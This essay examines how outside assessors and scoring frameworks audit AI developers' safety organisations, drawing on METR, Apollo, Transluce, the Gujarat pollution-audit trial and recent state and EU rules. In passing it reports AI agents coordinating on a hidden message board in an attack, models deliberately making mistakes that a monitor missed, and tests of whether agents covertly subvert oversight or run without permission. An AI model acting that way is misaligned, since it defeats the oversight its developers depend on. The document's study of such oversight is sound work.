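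Finally, the benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognise bad practice. An auditor who can't tell a serious attempt at elicitation from a feeble one will end up checking only that the paperwork is complete. The people who can tell the difference mostly work in the evaluation teams, so a company may want to recruit its auditors there. Those recruits would then be examining their former colleagues' work and, at first, their own. Under the profession's international standards, auditors should normally wait a year before they examine something they used to be responsible for, which is a long time when models change every few months.

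### Resident assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside organisations have tested OpenAI's models before release since GPT-4. They usually received a nearly finished model for a short time and knew little about how the company had made it or was using it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this approach could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it would like to do more embedded evaluation. But the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so pre-release testing would have missed it.

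In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people, reports that both companies sought significant control over publication in the negotiations that followed, because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. One measure under discussion was having company employees watch the evaluators work.

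Two days after that story appeared, Anthropic announced its terms for METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the six METR staff to resident bank examiners. The staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's reports. It also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but it gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish than it gives METR.

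OpenAI followed on November 16 by naming four assessors, each with a particular job, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is looking at whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. METR is searching for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

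| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for six people | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts |
| Scope | Risk assessments | Whether models subvert oversight and whether anyone would notice | How good OpenAI's alignment evaluations are |
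| Payment | Unclear; METR took no fees for earlier evaluations | Unclear | None, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Redaction | Narrow redactions, no veto | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| Delay | None reported | OpenAI can ask for one | OpenAI can ask for one |
| Termination | Ongoing, but voluntary | Planned for four months | Planned for six weeks, with a larger assessment intended for early 2027 |

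OpenAI's assessors have much less freedom than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

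These limits are directly relevant to what went wrong in the summer. An assessor who can only interview approved employees about an agreed subject probably wouldn't have learned of the first sighting of the agents' message board in late May, because nobody would have known to propose it as a subject, whereas an assessor who could read ordinary staff discussions might have.

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it in another way. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also lets the company keep the details of a problem raised by an employee out of the report by declining to confirm them. Apollo may then disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse too often. Employees also have reason to be cautious, because OpenAI fired a researcher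 over how he had communicated with METR.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would have kept the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack out of Transluce's public report. However, the board's Safety and Security Committee will get the complete report, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee, so unpublished findings can reach OpenAI's directors without going through its executives.

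Redaction can matter a lot under the better terms too. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but it reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a fair worry, but it leaves the public trusting METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, with little more evidence to check it against. METR did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

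Companies also have to worry about thieves who target the assessor. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to public models in March 2026, and that others probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Assessors can reduce this risk by working on the developer's premises and equipment, as METR does at Anthropic.

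### Assessing a company instead of a model

A system card covers one model at one launch. METR instead assessed four companies over the same month, from February 16 to March 16, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working in these companies could set themselves up to run without permission. It designed the assessment to be repeated at intervals, independently of launches, so that it covers models a company never releases and a launch date can't cut the testing short.

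According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first wrote a private report for each of the companies. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could use in the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report itself, but METR showed them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made small corrections in response.

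A company could also leave without anyone announcing it, as long as it had not yet approved any disclosures. All four named companies stayed, but readers can't know whether a fifth took part, disliked its private report and left. Probably no company would have joined a first attempt without this option. Later rounds should not include it, because the companies with the worst results have the most reason to use it.

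That August, METR also investigated the Hugging Face attack. Two of its staff, Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, worked with Ryan Greenblatt, a contractor for the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. The investigation took six days and drew on more than a thousand transcripts, according to Reed's *METR Probes Six-Day Hugging Face Incident Investigation* (2026).

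In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Mowshowitz found OpenAI's account lacking in self-reflection, especially about its decisions and safety culture, while METR's alarmed him far more. This is one reader's judgement, but it suggests that outsiders with the same raw material will sometimes tell the public more than the company does. The outsiders mainly examined what the agents did and why. An internal audit unit with the right to interview everyone involved would be well placed to answer the organisational question of why OpenAI's staff had missed the signs for weeks.

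### Depending on the company for access

An assessor can refuse a developer's money, as Transluce has done, but can't do the work without the developer's permission. METR has acknowledged that its work relies on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It also said it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is normally good practice, but METR mentions no similar care over flattering ones. Dropping only the unflattering ones biases an assessment in the developer's favor, even if each omission is reasonable.

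Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to step aside. He adds that it has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could take back any authority it has. He wrote this a month before Anthropic published its terms, which include a promise not to veto reports. That promise answers part of his criticism, but his point about authority still stands because Anthropic made the arrangement voluntarily.

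METR's published reviews give some evidence to the contrary. In March 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak and warned that the model might have behaved better because it knew it was being tested. METR was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, and added that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by July.

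METR is clearly willing to criticise Anthropic in public, but in both reviews it accepted the conclusion that mattered most to the company. Anthropic may have been right both times, or METR may have felt free to dispute the analysis but not the conclusion. Two reviews aren't enough to tell which explanation is correct.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to bank examiners, who have legal powers and whom a bank can't remove. Working inside a bank can still make examiners too deferential to it. In 2009 David Beim, a professor at Columbia Business School, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision in the years before the financial crisis and found that its staff deferred too much to the banks. One person told him that they had seen examiners captured in this way within three weeks. An AI assessor has the same daily contact with the company but none of the legal powers. Rotating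 assessors would help reduce the risk of capture, but the new ones wouldn't yet know the company.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants there with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) tested what would happen if plants no longer chose or paid their auditors.

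They worked with the regulator for two years, 2009 and 2010, and randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system. The other 240 carried on as before. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the plant.
- Independent engineers went back to some of the plants and repeated about a fifth of the auditors' measurements.
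- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' more closely.

The researchers also measured emissions at the plants that had kept the old system. Auditors there reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the real figure was 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. The plants under the new system responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones.

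Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where they had the new incentives. The improvement therefore didn't come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. But the trial introduced most of the changes together, so its results can't separate the effects of random assignment, the central fee and the repeat measurements.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture looks the most like the old system in Gujarat, because Anthropic chose the firm and pays it. According to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself has said pooled or government funding would be better. OpenAI pays Transluce nothing, but Transluce still depends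 on OpenAI and is in a similar position to an auditor in Gujarat who wanted next year's contract. OpenAI chose Transluce, approves the individual staff, decides on requests for more access, and will have a large say in whether the bigger assessment planned for 2027 goes ahead.

There are good reasons to expect far fewer false reports from AI assessors than from the Gujarat auditors, who sold a cheap, routine service and had little reputation to lose. METR, Apollo and Transluce have built their reputations on finding problems that companies missed, and a clean report from them would be worth little if clients could buy one. Gujarat's random assignment of auditors would be hard to copy, because so few organisations can do this work.

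The repeat measurements would be easier to copy. A second assessor could rerun a random fifth of the first one's tests. If the first assessor had shaded three results, the second would have about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of rerunning at least one of them, and with ten shaded results the chance would be 89%. This would work for a hacking test with a clear score, but badly for a judgement such as whether the remaining risk is low, where two honest assessors can disagree. Most of the questions that METR has to answer about Anthropic lack the legal limit and the measuring instrument that exist for smokestack emissions.

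Gujarat also had a regulator that could penalise a plant or shut it down. Changes to the auditors' pay and assignments made them more truthful, but the plants presumably cut pollution because they expected the regulator to act on the auditors' reports. For AI, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the new arrangements may achieve little if findings have little influence on development decisions. At OpenAI, the closest equivalent to that regulator is the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's unredacted findings and can halt a release.

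## Judging a developer's safety organisation from public documents

OpenAI's directors will see Transluce's full findings, but customers, investors and legislators have to judge the company by what it publishes. Developers describe their committees and procedures at length but rarely report what happened when somebody used them. An outsider can still learn a fair amount by collecting the right documents, asking the same questions about every developer, and noting whether each answer describes an event or an intention.

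### Documents to collect

- The safety framework, with its earlier versions. METR's list of twelve published frameworks is a good place to start, though companies have since replaced some of the versions on it.
- Any separate document about the company's legal duties. Anthropic and OpenAI each have one.
- The system cards and risk reports for the last few models, with the date of each next to the model's release date.
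- The whistleblowing policy, and the rules of any board committee on safety.
- Reports by outside assessors, including their terms of access and what the company removed.
- Incident reports, statements by former staff, and the company's replies.

Earlier versions of a document matter because companies sometimes weaken a promise without announcing it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compares two versions of xAI's framework. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. By August it had dropped that commitment and said only that it "may" show vetted outsiders unredacted versions of its publications.

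A company with a separate legal document can make its stronger promise in the voluntary framework while the legal penalties attach to the other document, so an outsider has to check both before relying on either. Google DeepMind has so far kept to a single framework. A GovAI staff member tentatively welcomes this in the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

### What the law requires

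California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risk, how it uses those assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and how its internal governance ensures that staff follow these processes. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

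The law lets the company choose the form of that governance. A developer can comply by having a central safety team, evaluators spread across its product groups, or one executive with a checklist, as long as it describes the arrangement and follows it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the published framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as one is legally unclear. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how the company implements its framework. A plain statement such as "this committee approves every release" therefore carries more weight in a legally required framework than in a blog post.

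At launch, the developer must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them. This rule covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, so even a very capable model can fall outside it if it was trained efficiently. The developer sends other information only to the state, including regular summaries of the risks from internal use and reports of serious incidents.

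SB 53 also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to investigate. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who made the report every month, and pass reports to their officers and directors every quarter. The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of a central safety team clearly qualifies, but a product engineer who runs a few safety tests alongside other work might have to argue that they do. A company with distributed evaluation should therefore include this responsibility in the job descriptions of those who share it.

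New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended version largely follows California's law. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually allows 15 days, and it creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Both laws face some uncertainty because a December 2025 federal executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

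The EU goes furthest into internal organisation. The safety and security chapter of its code of practice has signatories divide responsibility for the most serious risks into four parts:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it in the arrangement the code presumes adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or another independent body |
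| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners and watching how they do | An executive with no responsibility for research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the processes are adequate | Someone such as the head of internal audit |

This is close to the three lines model with the board added. Companies may divide the work differently if they show that their division is suitable. The third row is relevant to OpenAI's merger of July 2026. OpenAI has signed the code, and a vice president of research and safety doesn't fit the description of an executive without responsibility for research. OpenAI may have given the task to someone else, or it may divide responsibility differently.

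Under the code, developers should also give this work adequate staff, money and computing power. One sign of a healthy risk culture it lists is the use of anonymous surveys of whether staff feel able to raise concerns. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, while xAI signed only this chapter. The AI Act, on which the code is based, is binding, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break it. Outsiders see little of the resulting documents, because signatories send their full frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office and publish at most a summary.

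### Telling a promise from evidence

A statement is evidence of good safety work to the extent that a company with poor safety work would find it hard to make. Suppose, with invented figures, that evaluators can really delay a launch at half of all developers. If 90% of those developers and 70% of the others publish a description of a safety committee, reading one should raise an outsider's estimate that a developer's evaluators have this power only from 50% to 56%. Suppose also that 40% of the first group and 10% of the second report, in a given year, that a test result delayed a model. Such a report should raise the estimate from 50% to 80%, while a year without one should lower it only to 40%, since a good company may have had no reason to delay anything.

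| Question | Answer that is only a promise | Answer that counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests, and whom do they answer to? | "Dedicated teams" evaluate the models | Named authors and their manager, or a headcount |
| Who can stop a launch? | A committee reviews each release | A case in which a named body stopped one |
| Did they test the model that customers got? | The company retests after significant changes | A list of the versions tested and what changed afterwards |
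| What happens when evaluators disagree? | Staff may raise concerns without retaliation | A published minority view and the reply to it |
| Who checks the work? | Outside experts, "as appropriate" | The outsider's own report, with its scope and redactions |
| Do evaluators have enough resources? | "Appropriate" resources | The time and computing power spent on each test |

A developer that answers "yes" to a question about its safety practices may be describing something it only intends to do. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, answered that it had commissioned outside tests before releasing its model, but explained that it intended to share the model with certain organisations, which it preferred not to name. xAI answered that it had commissioned none, which was a worse answer but more useful to a reader.

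A well-drafted framework is also weak evidence of a good safety organisation. METR (2025) has released a template framework, based mainly on the EU code, with example wording and blanks for a company to fill in. Anyone may copy it, which helps small developers without a policy team but means that a complete, well-organised framework may reflect a few days of editing.

### How the framework study scores governance

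Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI developers' risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial answer, 50% for a moderate one, and 75%, 90% or 100% for increasingly thorough ones. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher made the first pass on governance, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

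Overall scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Governance scores ranged from 7% to 49%, again from Cohere to Anthropic, with a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power and meant them as an aspiration, so the comparison between companies is more informative than their distance from 100%. They also calculated that a company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 75% on governance, the highest figure of the four groups. Most of the governance practices that the study looks for therefore already exist in the industry, but each company has only a few of them.

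Google DeepMind scored 12% on governance, and readers can recalculate that figure from its parts. The criteria within each row of the table have equal weight.

| Part of governance | Weight | Scores on each criterion | Average | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | 0, 0, 50, 0 | 12.5% | 3.1 |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | 0, 10, 50, 0, 25, 0 | 14.2% | 2.8 |
| Audit | 20% | 10, 10 | 10% | 2.0 |
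| Oversight by the board and others | 20% | 0, 10 | 5% | 1.0 |
| Culture | 10% | 10, 25, 0 | 11.7% | 1.2 |
| Transparency | 5% | 25, 10, 50 | 28.3% | 1.4 |
| Total | 100% | | | 11.5 |

The 50 in the first row is the score for having a procedure for go/no-go decisions. The last zero in the second row is for a central risk function, a team that coordinates all the company's work on risk. The first 10 under audit is for internal audit, which the framework only implies by mentioning governance reviews.

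Small differences in the reviewers' judgements can change these totals. If the reviewers had given Google DeepMind 25% instead of 10% on both audit criteria, its governance score would have risen by three points, to just below Meta's 15%. The ranking of companies that scored in the teens therefore means very little, but the gap between Google DeepMind and Anthropic is too large for a few disputed judgements to explain.

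The study scored version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025. Google DeepMind added a governance section in April 2026, but the GovAI reviewer called it thin because it leaves out who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment, and what happens when teams disagree. Under the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an unnamed "appropriate governance function" can also allow a low-risk release, for instance to a few trusted testers, without the full capability assessment.

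### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute uses a wider range of evidence. For its summer 2026 index, it gathered public documents, press reports, benchmark results and survey answers on nine companies, and arranged them under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged those results to get each company's overall grade. Anthropic received the highest, a C+.

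Governance and accountability, one of the six areas, has four indicators. Three concern whistleblowing: how much of the policy is public, how good the policy is, and whether the company's record suggests that staff can safely use it. The fourth is whether the company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. Committees and risk owners are graded separately, under safety frameworks, so a company's governance grade doesn't show who can stop a launch.

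| Developer | Index, governance, summer 2025 | Index, governance, summer 2026 | Framework study, governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A- | B | 49% |
| OpenAI | C- | C | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | D | C- | 12% |
| Meta | D- | D+ | 15% |
| xAI | C- | F | 16% |
| Z.ai | D+ | F | Not scored |
| DeepSeek | D+ | F | Not scored |

The 2025 grades came from a slightly different panel, so a change of one step may only reflect who was grading. xAI's fall from C- to F is too large for the change of panel to explain. It may be partly because xAI didn't return the survey, for the first time since the index began, which left reviewers with less information. Reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing information. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and the French developer Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation there.

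Nobody outside the panel can reconstruct an index grade as the table above reconstructs Google DeepMind's 12%, because each expert decides how much each indicator matters and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. But the experts can consider conduct as well as documents. They found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match the companies' policies. Meta's policy was reasonable on paper, but the company was enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it.

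The institute's recommendations are more useful than the letters, because a company can act on them and an outsider can check whether it has. The institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, which would give the group a veto, with the drawbacks of any veto. It also recommends that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer, arrange an independent audit and make clear who has the authority to decide, and this advice is hard to object to.

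### Grading what is written

Scores like these mainly reward companies for writing things down. The index acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and may undervalue safety culture, and the framework study excludes system cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues had good reason to exclude them, since counting everything would favour companies that publish more. But leaving them out can make the score a poor measure of a company's actual safety work. Google DeepMind's framework used to name three councils that reviewed its decisions. In September 2025 the company replaced the names with general wording, and its score for having an advisory committee fell, although the councils may have kept meeting as before.

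xAI shows the opposite error. It scored 58% on culture, second only to Anthropic's 63%, because its framework promised to protect whistleblowers and raised the possibility of surveying staff about future developments. It published that framework in 2025, when its safety team was tiny. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, outscored OpenAI on governance by 38% to 35%, helped by a management risk committee and a commitment to annual external audits. SaferAI, which ran the study, had contributed to writing G42's framework. It disclosed this, and the committee may be excellent, but the case shows how much a company can gain from knowing what the graders want to read.

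A company with distributed evaluation loses few points directly for having no central unit to describe. If Google DeepMind had earned 100% instead of 0% for a central risk function, its governance score would have risen by 3.3 points and its overall score by less than one. Together, the criteria that call for a central risk function, a risk officer or a management-level committee account for about 16 of the 100 governance points, so a company with none of these bodies could in theory still score 84% on governance.

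A more serious weakness is that none of the 20 governance criteria covers whom the evaluators answer to, who sets their pay, or whether they see a model early enough to test it properly. The score therefore can't distinguish a strong distributed arrangement from a weak one, or a central team that stops launches from one whose reports are ignored. OpenAI received 90% for having the Safety Advisory Group. Leadership can decide without the group, but this lowered OpenAI's score only on a different criterion, the ability to challenge management, where its 50% was still the highest score any developer received.

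### Signs of practice

Release and publication dates are the easiest evidence to collect. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 that July without a card and published one in August. A late card may mean that the developer tested the model late or only that it wrote up the results late, and outsiders usually can't tell which. Either way, people were using the model before anyone outside the company could read about its risks. For models covered by SB 53, publishing late may now also break the law.

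Results in a card that look bad for the company are more credible than good ones, because the company had a reason to leave them out. OpenAI's admission that its monitor missed most of Astra's deliberate mistakes is better evidence of honest testing than passed benchmarks are. A reader has reason to ask why a card covers only an earlier version of the model, or omits a risk that the previous card covered.

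Delays are strong evidence when the company gives the reason and the date. OpenAI's slowdown of Astra in August 2026 and its decision that autumn to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra both count, though they would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had said who made the decisions. Customers rarely hear about a delay if the company never announced a launch date, so such evidence will understate the caution of companies that plan quietly.

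Published disagreement is rarer and probably more informative, since a company that publishes its critics' objections must at least have read them. Anthropic has released an internal review alongside one of its risk reports, and METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning.

Vacancies and staff changes are also worth tracking, because comparing published frameworks may not reveal them. OpenAI went almost a year without naming a head of Preparedness, and for most of that time its framework described the same process as before.

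### The procedure applied to Google DeepMind

On the first question, who tests the models and whom they answer to, Google DeepMind has named some leaders and councils but has not published a reporting line. On the second, who can stop a launch, its public documents mention only the unnamed governance function. More information is available on the third. The company's disclosure of late changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro is slightly unfavourable evidence, because the model card omitted them. In its 2026 framework, the company promises to repeat the full assessment for a later version only if that version is meaningfully more capable and the company believes that this could undermine its earlier case for release. The company itself judges whether both conditions are met.

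Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google DeepMind has not published a whistleblower policy, though according to the index it has shared some details or related policies. The reviewers also noted complaints of retaliation. Outside experts take part "as needed". The framework gives no figures for staff or computing power.

The public documents leave outsiders with one piece of evidence, several promises and a number of gaps, which isn't enough to tell how independent Google DeepMind's evaluators are. Its tests may be as good as any other developer's, and the index places it close to OpenAI and Anthropic on risk assessment. A large customer or an investor could fill the most important gaps by asking who has the authority to stop a release, whom the head of evaluations reports to, and when a test result last delayed a model. The company could answer all three questions in a paragraph without revealing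 anything about how its models work.
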